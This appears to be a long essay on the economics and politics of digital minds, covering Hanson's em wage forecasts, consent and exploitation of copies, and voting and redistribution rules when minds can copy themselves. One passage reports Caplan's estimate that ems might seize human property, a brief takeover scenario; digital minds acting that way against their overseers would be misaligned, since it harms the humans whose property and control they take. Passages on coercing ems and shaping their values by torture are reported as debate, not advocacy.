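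Hanson advises people who fear this outcome to own a share of everything, including the firms that lend to uploads, so that rising returns on capital make up for falling wages. Clan C would have needed 600 units instead of 100 to keep its old income. This advice helps people who already have something to invest, and Hanson recognises that others may fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

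### Limits on copying

Governments might ban copying or tax it. Hanson thinks a ban in one country would only delay the change until another country allowed copying, and that enforcing a worldwide ban would require surveillance that would be hard to manage. He told Gizmodo that minimum-wage laws could force wages up, though at a cost to the places that passed them. His case is strongest for a world of rival states and weaker if a few companies make most of the hardware that can run a mind, since governments could then supervise the factories.

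To protect wages, a law would have to limit both the number of minds and the amount of hardware employers could devote to fast workers. If speed is proportional to hardware, an employer could run one willing worker at a hundred times human speed and get as much work as from a hundred copies at human speed, at least in jobs that one mind can do alone. Pay for each subjective year of work would then fall as far as if the employer had made the copies.

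Clans might limit their own copying. In the example, clan C supplies all the copies. If it stopped at 588, there would be 700 workers earning 3 credits each, and 500 units would sit idle, keeping the rent at 1. Each copy would keep 2 credits, and clan C as a whole would receive 1,476 credits instead of 200. Hanson expects some clans to centralise decisions about copying for this reason. But a single willing member of clan B with the same skills could rent the idle units and fill them with its own copies, which would bring the wage and the rent back to 2. Restraint therefore works only in trades where one clan is much better than the rest, or where all the capable clans can keep an agreement. Wages might also stay above subsistence in work that depends on originality, because many copies of one person may think too much alike.

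### Hardware, land and the demand for work

Minds would keep more of their wages if factories produced hardware faster than anyone could fill it, but only while something slowed copying. One delay Hanson mentions is that people learn most jobs by watching their co-workers, so a trade can't absorb a million newcomers at once. Once such delays ended, plentiful hardware would lower wages. If factories in the example could supply any number of new units at a rent of 1 credit, copying would continue until the wage was also 1. The owners of existing hardware would lose half their rent, and the copies would still keep nothing.

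Hanson's book assumes that the em economy doubles every month. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubts that hardware would multiply so fast. He wrote on Econlib that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, because there are hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws and shortages of natural resources. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming and industry, both of which brought huge jumps in growth. If Caplan is right, the owners of hardware would collect high rents for much longer. The disagreement matters less to the copies, since slow construction raises their rent and fast construction lowers their wage. The two economists mostly agree on wages. Caplan reported on Econlib that both expect intelligent machines to earn only their subsistence while humans consume well above theirs.

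A standard equation shows what could hold wages up. Hanson's 1994 article suggests treating output as roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Suppose output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, each worker is paid what one more worker would add to output, so the wage is (1−α) × A × (K/L)^α. If α is one half and copying multiplies the number of workers by 100 while capital grows only fourfold, the wage falls to a fifth of its earlier level. Technology would have to become five times as productive to restore it.

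Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to human wages once AI systems can do human work. In the short term, AI workers may be much easier to accumulate than physical capital, which would push wages down, though technical progress could offset this or even raise wages. Over the long run, progress is likely to slow, and land and energy will remain scarce because investment cannot produce more of them. Epoch AI therefore finds it highly plausible that human wages will eventually fall below subsistence. Digital minds could still earn enough to cover their costs then, because a human body is likely to be far more expensive to maintain than the hardware for one mind.

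Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016), questioned whether anybody would want so many minds. Human populations grew to the edge of subsistence because sexual desire produces children, he wrote, but ems have no urge to copy themselves, and it would be irrational to build hardware just to house more free software. In Hanson's argument, investors would pay for copies to earn a return, even if nobody wanted copies for their own sake, but this requires customers for the copies' work. Hanson told Woolsey that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling. This does not explain why the humans who own the economy would keep enlarging it after they had everything they wanted.

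### What life at running cost would be like

Poverty would be less harsh for a digital mind than for a human. Hanson says that poor ems need never be hungry, sick or dirty, and that they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. But their leisure would be limited, because every hour of it uses hardware that somebody has to pay for. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. A mind that earns four times its running cost could pay for a year of hardware with three months' wages and choose what to do with the rest. A mind that earns only its running cost can't save, and would lose its hardware if its income stopped.

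Hanson also observes that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan thinks this comparison would only make things worse for a parent who learned that their child would live that way. The history does show that people can value such lives, but a landlord generally could not switch those people off, as the owner of the hardware could with a digital mind.

Even a mind that earned enough to cover its rent could lose its hardware to a newer edition. If the new edition can do 3 credits' worth of work on a unit where the old one does 2, it can outbid the old mind for that unit. An original member of clan C, who owns a unit, could stay on it and give up the higher rent, but a copy that rents its unit would not have that option.

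Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds facing early replacement would have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives, if dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, or unfair when others do live long. If death is also bad in itself, the number of deaths matters. When a unit runs minds at human speed and receives a new one every month, twelve minds die for each year of life.

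Hanson expects many ems to accept short lives. In his scenario, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it is over. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, describes a surgeon who sleeps for one night and then has her rested state saved. A fresh copy replaces her whenever she tires, so the hospital never pays for another night's sleep. An employer could also let one em take a holiday every day and make a thousand copies of it each morning. Each copy would remember a life of leisure, work for 24 hours and then end.

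Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they chose not to remember, much as a person might forget a party after drinking too much. Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* predicts conflict instead, because every spur would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. Hanson's comparison is most convincing when a nearly identical copy survives, and it offers little comfort to an old edition replaced by a different mind. Alexander notes that the philosophical question hardly affects the forecast, since the ems who don't mind ending are the ones who will volunteer.

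### Why consent may not protect a copied worker

Volunteering of this kind worries Bostrom and Shulman. They hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent, but that such consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect even an AI as capable as a human adult.

Among humans, consent protects workers partly because people differ. Most will refuse a degrading job, so the employer has to improve the terms until enough people accept. An unusually compliant person can take only one such job. But if that person can make a million copies of themselves, the employer can fill every vacancy on the original terms. Every worker has agreed, and the result can still be what Bostrom and Shulman call an "enormous exploited underclass".

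A developer could also design a mind to want the job. Asking such a mind for its consent would show only whether the design had worked. In 1994, Hanson wrote that someone might shape an upload's values by cruder methods, such as drugs or even torture, restarting the same saved mind after each attempt. He did not advocate this, and he thought ordinary human values might be flexible enough to make it unnecessary.

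Bostrom and Shulman accept some design of motives, since a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences. They think it better to create minds that will approve of having been created, but add that one should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. Applying this rule requires judging a mind's welfare without relying on its own report, which would be very difficult for minds unlike any human.

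Hanson views choice more favourably. He argues that uploads who make many copies show that they prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, as parents show that they prefer children to a life of leisure. This is persuasive for the contract lawyer, who formed her values before anybody thought of copying her, but much less so for the uploads that remain after many rounds in which investors financed whoever asked for least.

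### Caplan and Hanson on docile workers

Caplan thinks this selection would go much further than Hanson admits. On Econlib, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also asked why owners would not threaten ems with hunger, pain and sudden death to make them work.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. He argued that the best guide to ems should be the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by threats of pain. He added that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong.

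Caplan answered that this research concerns workers who can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He also suggested that slave-owners often mixed threats with rewards because an owner who knows little about what each worker can do will set some quotas too high and punish people for nothing. Most ems would descend from a few exceptional humans, so their owners would know their abilities well and could rely on punishment much more.

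Neither side has evidence from workers like these. The Soviet scientists are a single case, in which patriotism and privilege may have mattered as much as fear. Hanson's research is broader, but Caplan is right about its limits. The owner of a saved mind could settle the matter by running it once under threat and once with rewards and comparing the work. If threats produced better work, only law or conscience would stop owners from using them.

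Hanson also argues that slavery would not be profitable, because wages near subsistence leave an owner almost nothing to take. In the three-clan economy, clan A can lease a unit to a free copy for 2 credits or use it to run a slave who does 2 credits' worth of work, so the slave adds nothing to the clan's income. But if threats made the slave work a quarter harder, the unit would yield 2.5 credits, and slave-owners could outbid free copies for hardware. Hanson's argument therefore works only if he is also right that pain would not make workers more productive.

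To measure their disagreement, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims he chose from them to be wrong. Hanson's own count, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, was 63 per cent, or 31 per cent without the objections that came from regarding ems as robot-like. He said the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots.

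Caplan (2016) expected most ems to be slaves in effect because most humans would not see them as human and legal systems would not treat them as human. He also argued that the first owners, guided only by self-interest, would choose which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke. Elsewhere on Econlib (2016), he agreed that sympathy, even between strangers, strongly affects how courts and managers treat people now, but he expected ems to receive very little of it.

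Hanson objected in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either have expected decent treatment or have died against their will. They could also have been mistaken about how they would be treated. Hanson himself had suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, and they could not negotiate.

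Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, and did not change his mind. Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of the review's historical claims were wrong and others debatable. The review usefully distinguishes control of a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A law could let a lender collect part of a copy's income while forbidding anyone to hurt the copy.

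Caplan also questioned whether human owners would be safe. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance of seizure in that year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope that humans would keep their wealth. Caplan himself expects a lower risk, because he thinks owners would select ems so docile that they would pose no serious threat, though this would also make them easy to exploit.

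### Copying without a market

Low wages in the three-clan economy depend on copying as much as on prices. If the markets were the same but the population were fixed and worked at human speed, all 112 minds would keep earning 12 credits a year.

Suppose instead that an elected council takes over the 1,200 units and gives every mind an equal share, without limiting copies. Each of the 112 minds receives 10.7 units. Each new copy raises its clan's total holding at the expense of the other clans, so every clan has a reason to make more. When there are 1,200 minds, each has one unit, which is just enough to run at human speed. When there are 2,400, each runs at half that speed. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that unlimited population growth would make claims to public transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

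The council would still remove an important inequality. In the market, each original member of clan A receives 800 credits a year while the copies keep nothing, whereas under the council everyone is equally poor. A society that objects to this inequality can change who owns the hardware. If it also wants minds to have more than their running costs, it has to limit copying or the claims that copies can make, whether it allocates computing power by vote or by price.

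## Majority decision over who gets how much

Suppose the three clans agree to stop copying, so the economy keeps its 112 minds and 1,200 units of hardware. The 100 members of clan C own only one unit each, but they have 89 per cent of the votes. If a majority decides who gets how much computing power, clan C can take the hardware of clans A and B. Defenders of majority decision have to explain why clan C should have this power, and economists have tried to predict how much such a majority would take.

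### Why a majority might have the right to decide

One argument is that all minds should have an equal say, because they all need hardware and none has a natural right to rule the others. With only two options, this leads almost directly to majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Requiring a two-thirds majority would favour whichever option was already in force, in this case the existing ownership of hardware.

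A commenter on *Ideas wanted* doubted that equal standing would make sense among ems, arguing that humans have equal rights because their abilities, needs and desires are so similar, and that ems could differ far more. This is a better objection to equal shares than to equal votes, because a mind that needs ten units just to think may deserve more hardware than others but would not necessarily deserve more votes.

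Another argument is based on consent. A decision about hardware binds everyone, and unanimity would let any single mind block it. Under majority rule, a proposal can pass against the wishes of at most 55 of the 112 minds. Under a nine-tenths rule, 100 minds could want a change and still not get it. But the outvoted minds have not agreed to anything, and if they lose every time, they have little reason to accept the procedure. Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* presents the jurist Bruno Leoni's view that buyer and seller both get something they want from a trade, while a vote produces winners and losers. The difference is smaller when the supply of hardware is fixed, since Z was outbid in the ten-unit auction and got nothing. Z kept its money, though, whereas a mind that loses a vote may lose hardware it already owned.

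The argument most specific to digital minds has three steps:

1. Whoever controls the hardware can stop the minds that run on it.
2. Nobody should have that power over others without answering to them.
3. So the minds that depend on the hardware should control it together.

If clan A owned all 1,200 units, the other minds could run only with its permission, and any contract they signed to get it would be little evidence of consent. But 112 units are enough to run every mind at human speed, and it is less clear why a majority should control the other 1,088. One reason is that large holdings would probably bring political power. If clan A's two members used all their hardware for speed, they would have 800 subjective years per calendar year to plan and lobby, eight times as many as all of clan C.

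Another commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested that an election can prevent a war by showing roughly how many fighters each side could raise, so the weaker side can give up without fighting. This works only if votes reflect strength. A hundred slow minds might easily outvote two fast ones but lose a fight against them if the fast ones controlled the power supply.

### Power over the property system

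The digital majority that Shulman and Bostrom describe would control both transfer payments and property law, and control of property law is much more powerful. A majority that controlled only transfers would have to leave owners with something to tax the next year, but one that controlled property law could abolish private ownership of hardware, cancel the debts that copies owe to their lenders, or make all land common property. It could do this even if its population stopped growing. If there were eight billion humans and a fixed population of eighty billion digital minds, humans would have 9 per cent of the votes.

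A society could avoid this outcome by letting only humans vote. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already treat their own citizens more generously than poorer foreigners, but ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would resemble racial supremacy. They also suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement. Elections would continue, but whoever designed the voters would largely have decided the results beforehand.

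All this assumes digital minds would vote together. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Such minds might disagree about hardware as much as humans do, in which case a human minority could decide close votes. The danger is greater if nearly all digital minds are poor and nearly all owners are human, because even very different minds would then have the same financial interest.

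### How much a majority would take

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) explains why a poor majority might not take everything. In its model, the government takes the same fraction of everybody's earnings and pays everybody the same amount. Voters know that a higher tax makes people work less, which leaves less to share. Richer voters prefer lower taxes, so the rate preferred by the voter with the median income defeats any other rate in a majority vote.

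Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, use a simpler version that replaces the choice between work and leisure with a general cost of taxation. Suppose that a tax at rate t wastes a·t²/2 of total output. A mind with income y then ends up with

(1 − t)y + tȳ − (a·t²/2)ȳ

where ȳ is the mean income. The first term is what the mind keeps, the second is its equal share of the revenue, and the third is its share of the waste. The number a sets how costly taxation is. Doubling the tax rate quadruples the waste.

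Let m be the median voter's income. A small increase in t costs this voter m, brings in ȳ, and adds waste of a·t·ȳ, all multiplied by the size of the increase. The voter wants to raise the tax until the gain and the costs balance, which happens when

t = (1 − m/ȳ) / a

If the median voter is richer than the mean, that voter's best rate is zero. If the formula gives a rate above 1, the voter takes everything.

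We can apply this to the three clans by treating each mind's hardware as its income. The median is 1 unit and the mean is 10.7, so m/ȳ is 0.093. With a = 2, the majority chooses a tax of about 45 per cent.

| Clan | Units per mind before | Kept after tax | Payment received | Units per mind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 218.7 | 2.7 | 221.3 |
| B | 30 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

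Members of clan C more than triple their holdings, although members of clan A still have about 69 times as much as they do. The tax wastes about 247 of the 1,200 units, because owners hide hardware, leave it idle or use it to avoid the tax. A higher rate would make clan C poorer, because the clan would lose more from the extra waste than it gained.

The result depends heavily on *a*, which nobody knows. With *a* = 4, the tax would be 23 per cent and a member of clan C would end up with 2.1 units. With *a* = 1, the tax would be 91 per cent and the same mind would end up with 5.4 units. If *a* were below about 0.9, the majority would divide everything equally.

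Meltzer and Richard's model includes labour but no capital. A tax can lead people to work less, but it can't reduce the hardware that already exists, so a single surprise seizure might waste almost nothing. The owners would then expect another seizure and stop building. The economist Holger Strulik found that, in a version of the model where capital accumulates, the incentive to tax rises as the gains from further accumulation shrink. A poor majority might therefore tax hardware lightly while its supply was growing quickly, then heavily once growth slowed.

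Inequality affects the tax in this model only through the gap between median and mean, so a more unequal society does not always choose a higher tax. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a society whose three equal groups earn 2, 3 and 7 with one whose groups earn 0, 4 and 8. Both have a mean of 4. The second is more unequal, but its median voter earns the mean and wants no tax, while the median voter in the first earns 3 and wants some. The tax also depends on who can vote. If only minds with at least 30 units could vote in the three-clan economy, all 12 voters would be richer than the mean and would choose a tax of zero.

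### Why Hanson expects little redistribution

In his post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson says he thinks ems would redistribute less than people do now. Governments today redistribute little between nations or generations, and they leave inequality among siblings to parents. Most political argument about redistribution concerns differences in average income between families in the same nation at the same time. Hanson says this is among the smallest inequalities, and that in the United States it is only a third as large as the inequality between siblings. He suggests that people care about it because it resembles the inequality that foragers once reduced by sharing, or because opportunists find it the most profitable kind to redistribute.

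Hanson expects ems to follow the same pattern. Each clan would handle inequality among its own members, and cities would do little for one another, so the inequality left to address would be between clans in the same city. One clan can be better off than another because its average member is richer, or because it has more members and more resources in total. If competition pushes most wages close to subsistence, average members will earn similar amounts. Clans will differ enormously in size, but he sees little precedent for correcting that, because governments almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few.

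This is consistent with Meltzer and Richard. Suppose one clan has 1,000 minds, another has 10, and every mind owns one unit of hardware. The larger clan has a hundred times as much hardware, but the median and mean holdings per mind are both one unit, so the formula gives a tax of zero.

The predictions differ when some minds own much more hardware than others. In the earlier example where copies filled every spare unit, all 1,200 minds earned a wage of 2 credits a year, so a vote on taxing wages alone would redistribute nothing. But 1,088 of those minds paid their whole wage in rent, while each member of clan A had an income of 800. Median income after rent is zero and the mean is 2, so with a = 2 the majority would choose a tax of 50 per cent. Hanson's forecast is plausible for a society that votes only on taxing wages, or one in which minds own similar amounts of hardware, but much less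 plausible if a few owners collect rent from a poor majority that can vote.

Hanson expects that humans would pay ems if both belonged to the same redistribution system, because typical ems would have less money than the poorest humans. A system that allowed for ems' lower living costs might instead encourage poor humans to become ems, or even require it before giving them aid. He also notes that the most successful humans would found huge clans whose members lived near subsistence, while ordinary humans might make a few copies and provide for them well. Taxing the richer minds would then, oddly, take from the descendants of less successful people and give to the descendants of more successful ones.

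The two accounts also assume different motives. Meltzer and Richard's median voter wants more income and will tax anyone who has it. Hanson gives more weight to inherited norms and to war. He reports that over the last two centuries, large increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, jumped from 15 to 67 per cent in 1917. He says that after allowing for wars, increases in top rates did not correlate with wealth, democracy or the ideology of the governing party. He concludes only that em cities might redistribute more if they often fought large, expensive wars. Top rates are an incomplete measure of redistribution, because a government can also redistribute a great deal through moderate taxes that everybody pays.

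A smaller difference is that the owners of a city's hardware might live and vote elsewhere, since Hanson imagines ems living in city-states. The ems renting the hardware could then tax the machines but not the owners' incomes.

### What democracies have done

Evidence from human democracies partly supports Meltzer and Richard. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that became democratic with the others. Democracy was associated with a long-run rise of about 16 per cent in tax revenue as a share of national income, so a country that had collected 20 per cent would collect about 23. But they found no consistent effect on inequality. They present these results as correlations rather than proof of cause, and note that data on inequality are poor.

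Other researchers have tested whether a wider gap between rich and poor leads to more redistribution. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, used data on American states from 1979 to 1991. Unlike Meltzer and Richard in their own tests, they found little support for the model. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, acknowledge that data often contradict the prediction, so they treat inequality from different sources separately.

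Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why voters might get less than the model predicts. One is that the rich may respond to losing formal power by spending more on lobbying or on influencing political parties. The researchers found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land, and they interpret this as a sign that landowners had partly captured politics. Concentrated ownership of hardware could have a similar effect, since clan A could use its 800 subjective years to lobby heavily.

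The middle class may also use its votes to take from both the rich and the poor. This would be difficult in the three-clan economy, because clans A and B have only 12 votes between them, but it could happen wherever the middle class is large enough to choose its allies.

Democracy can also increase inequality by opening markets to people whom the previous regime excluded, since some of them then become much richer than others. Inequality rose in South Africa after apartheid ended in 1994, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of the rise to growing differences among formerly excluded people. Inequality might likewise grow among digital minds that won the right to own hardware.

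These findings make it unsafe to assume that clan C would vote for a 45 per cent tax and get it. They are also a poor guide to how much the clan would take, because the median voter in every human democracy in the data has had at least a tenth of the mean income.

### Why a vote on shares has no stable result

Meltzer and Richard's voters can choose only one number, the tax rate. Clan C would do better without that restriction. If its members took all the hardware from clans A and B, they would have 12 units each. But 57 votes are enough for a majority, so 57 members of clan C could also exclude the other 43 and have about 21 units each.

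For example, three minds, P, Q and R, might share a machine that runs one of them at a time for 12 hours a day. Each starts with four hours, and any two of them can change the schedule.

| Proposal | P | Q | R | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First change | 6 | 6 | 0 | P and Q |
| Second change | 9 | 0 | 3 | P and R |
| Third change | 4 | 4 | 4 | Q and R |

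After three votes the three minds are back where they started, and P and Q can begin again. No other schedule would be safer, because under any schedule at least one mind has some time, which the other two can vote to take and split between them.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that this is normal when voters choose among options that differ in more than one dimension. In general, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any outcome to almost any other, even one that is worse for everyone. Suppose proposals may leave the machine idle for part of the day. Starting from four hours each, P and Q vote for 5, 5 and 0 hours for P, Q and R. Q and R replace that with 0, 6 and 1. P and R then replace that with 1, 0 and 2, which leaves all three minds with less time than they started with.

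The votes go this way only if each mind supports whichever schedule is better for it at each step, without looking further ahead. Somebody who controlled the order of the proposals could exploit this by closing the meeting once their preferred schedule had won. McKelvey's result is often called the chaos theorem, a name that Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* describes as somewhat misleading because it suggests that majority decisions must be random. Real assemblies do reach decisions, but the majority's preferences alone often do not determine them, which leaves much of the power with whoever sets the agenda.

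A majority can also gain from wasteful projects when voters may not transfer wealth directly to themselves. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes three people who each start with a third of the total wealth. Two of them vote to spend all of it on projects that benefit only themselves and return five sixths of the cost. Each of the two ends up with five twelfths of the original wealth instead of four twelfths, and the third person has nothing. The two would gain from any project that returned more than two thirds of its cost. A direct transfer would have given them half each, so if a majority is going to exploit a minority, taking the money openly is the least wasteful way to do it.

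When coalitions change, a group that expects to lose power later has some reason to treat others fairly now. *Complexities of Majority Voting* questions the habit of speaking of "the majority" and "the minority" as fixed groups. R, for example, loses the first vote but wins the next two.

That reason is weaker when minds are dividing running time. A human who loses a vote on taxes can still campaign before the next one, but a mind with no running time cannot make anybody an offer. Suppose only running minds can vote, and each majority excludes as many minds as it can. Then 57 of the 112 minds exclude 55, 29 of the 57 exclude 28, and so on until, after seven votes, two minds have all 1,200 units. Minds that foresaw this would hesitate before the first vote, since each member of the first majority would have nearly an even chance of being excluded in the second. Even selfish voters might therefore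 want a rule that guarantees every mind some running time.

Clan loyalty would also stop the process. If clan C always voted together and divided its gains equally, the other clans could not tempt any of its members away. The result would be stable, but 12 minds would lose every vote.

### How many votes should be enough

A society could make it harder to take anyone's hardware by requiring more than a bare majority. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock ask what rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. The more votes a decision needs, the less that person expects to lose from decisions that others impose. But reaching agreement also takes more time and bargaining, and the amount rises steeply near unanimity because every remaining voter can demand large concessions in return for agreeing.

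Some invented figures show how the two costs combine. If q is the share of voters who must agree, a voter expects to lose 100 × (1 − q) credits from being outvoted and to spend 10 × q/(1 − q) credits on reaching agreement. In the last column, the losses from being outvoted are ten times as large, while the spending on reaching agreement is unchanged.

| Share who must agree | Loss from being outvoted | Cost of agreement | Total | Total with tenfold losses |
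|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 | 510 |
| 68% | 32 | 21 | 53 | 341 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 95% | 5 | 190 | 195 | 240 |

The best rule requires about 68 per cent for the smaller stakes and 90 per cent for the larger ones. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a sensible constitution would use different rules for different decisions, with stricter ones for changes to property rights. They see nothing special about 51 per cent. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, questions how much their method can settle, since the answer depends on the shape of the two curves. If each additional vote took less effort to win than the one before, the best rule might be unanimity.

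May's theorem suggests another objection to requiring more than a simple majority. Simple majority rule is special because it does not favour the existing arrangement, while a stricter rule protects whatever distribution was in place when the society adopted it. A mind that starts with one unit of computing power might worry less about being outvoted than about never being able to change anything.

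Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning also requires that voters do not know which side they will usually be on. They say it has little relevance to a society whose groups form predictable coalitions, if one group has a clear advantage from the start. The three clans are such a society, because clan C has 89.3 per cent of the votes. A four-fifths rule would not restrain it, while a nine-tenths rule would give clans A and B a veto. Each clan can work this out in advance, so choosing the rule would reopen the dispute over the hardware.

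Minds that really did not know which clan they would belong to might agree on more. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that such people would want some redistribution as insurance, because an extra unit matters more to someone who has one unit than to someone who has 400. Private companies could not easily sell this insurance, because few buyers would have enough wealth at the start to pay for it and insured people might work less. But a simple majority would probably redistribute more than the insurance required, and the money would go to the winning coalition, whose members might not be poor.

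Limiting what a majority may vote for is an alternative to requiring more votes. Buchanan and Tullock note that people have less to fear from being outvoted when laws must apply to everyone in the same way, so they can accept smaller majorities. If clan C may choose which minds pay and which receive, clans A and B can lose everything. If it may only tax all hardware at one rate and share the revenue equally, they lose about 45 per cent of their hardware and receive a small payment back.

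## Counting votes when voters can copy themselves

Clan C's 89 per cent majority depended on an agreement among the three clans to stop copying. If they drop the agreement but keep one vote for each mind, Clan A's two members can use their 800 units to run 800 minds at human speed. Clan B can respond by running 300 minds on its 300 units. Clan C has no spare hardware, so it stays at 100 minds.

| Clan | Share of hardware | Share of votes before copying | After A copies | After A and B copy |
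|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 66.7% |
| B | 25.0% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 25.0% |
| C | 8.3% | 89.3% | 11.0% | 8.3% |

At the end, the law still gives each mind one vote, but each clan's share of the votes equals its share of the hardware, as it would if the law gave one vote per unit of hardware. Clan C could use its majority to ban copying, but it would have to act before clan A finished making 798 copies, and then inspect clan A's machines to enforce the ban.

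The race can continue below human speed. If the law counts minds that run at a tenth of that speed, clan A can run 8,000 of them, and the other clans have to do the same to keep up. Each clan's share of the vote stays the same, but everyone now runs at the slowest speed the law counts.

Copies could also be made just for election day. Clan A's members could run fast all year, make their copies an hour before the vote and delete them an hour after it. They could also rent other clans' machines for those hours, so a clan's votes would depend on how much it spent as well as how many machines it owned. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would amend their constitutions so that elections weren't won by whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

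Clan A's plan requires loyal copies. If all 800 share the clan's hardware equally, every mind in the economy owns one unit, and taxing hardware to fund equal payments would benefit nobody. But if the two original members keep the hardware, their copies must rent it from them and would gain from taxing them. A copy starts with its original's opinions but may have different financial interests. This is why Bostrom and Shulman worry most about minds whose makers can rely on them to support a cause.

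### Why voting weight becomes proportional to hardware

A society might try to stop the race by giving fast minds more votes, so that splitting no longer pays. Let f(x) be the number of votes for a mind that runs on x units. A mind with x + y units gains by splitting unless

f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

and two minds with x and y units gain by merging unless

f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y).

Both conditions hold only if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Then f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on. Two halves make a whole, so f(½) is half of f(1), and the same reasoning gives f(x) = xf(1) for every other fraction. If more hardware never means fewer votes, this formula must hold for irrational numbers too. The only possible rule is therefore f(x) = kx, where k is the number of votes per unit of hardware.

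Clan A's total under four different rules shows what goes wrong with the others.

| Votes for a mind with x units | Clan A as 800 minds | As two minds | As one mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2 | 1 |
| √x | 800 | 40 | 28 |
| x | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| x² | 800 | 320,000 | 640,000 |

The square-root rule is a compromise that clans can defeat by splitting. Before anyone copies, it gives clan C 51 per cent of the votes and clan A 21 per cent. But clan A can multiply its votes by 20 if it splits completely, and once clan B also splits completely, the shares return to 67, 25 and 8 per cent. Quadratic voting, which makes each extra vote cost a voter more than the last, has a similar weakness.

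Bitcoin's designers faced nearly the same problem. Bitcoin is a payment network with no central administrator, in which computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions. The winner receives a reward, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to the computing power it contributes. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, asked which other reward schemes could work for anonymous miners who may join freely. They required that the scheme ignore miners' identities and that miners gain nothing by combining or by posing as several miners. They proved that any such scheme must pay rewards as Bitcoin does. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* derives the same proportional rule from a similar list of properties.

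Leshno and Strack also found that their conditions cannot all hold if miners dislike risk. Such miners prefer a small steady income to a rare large prize, so they gain by merging even when the average reward stays the same. Minds that feared losing an important vote would have a similar reason to join larger blocs.

Votes in proportion to computing power, however, do not produce proportional results. A Bitcoin miner with 8 per cent of the computing power wins about 8 per cent of the rewards, but a clan with 8 per cent of the votes may never win a majority decision, and clan A, with 67 per cent, would win all of them. To imitate Bitcoin more closely, the clans could draw one unit at random for each decision and let its owner decide. Clan A would then get its way two times in three and clan C one time in twelve. That might be tolerable for a long series of small decisions, but few societies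 would want to settle the ownership of all hardware with one draw.

The derivation assumes that voting weight depends only on hardware. A society that also knows when each mind began, or which mind it came from, has more rules to choose from.

### Voting when nobody knows who is a copy

It may sometimes be impossible to tell copies from unrelated voters. Internet polls already have this problem, because one person can open several accounts. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no participant gains by taking part under several identities, a condition that majority rule does not meet.

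Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out what remains. Each vote ranks all the options, and the rule may use chance. It has to meet four conditions:

- It looks only at the votes, and not at who cast them.
- It treats all options alike, which economists call neutrality.
- No voter ever does better by staying away.
- No voter ever does better by casting additional votes, whether these match the first one or not.

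Every rule that meets these conditions works the same way. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, a coin toss decides between them.

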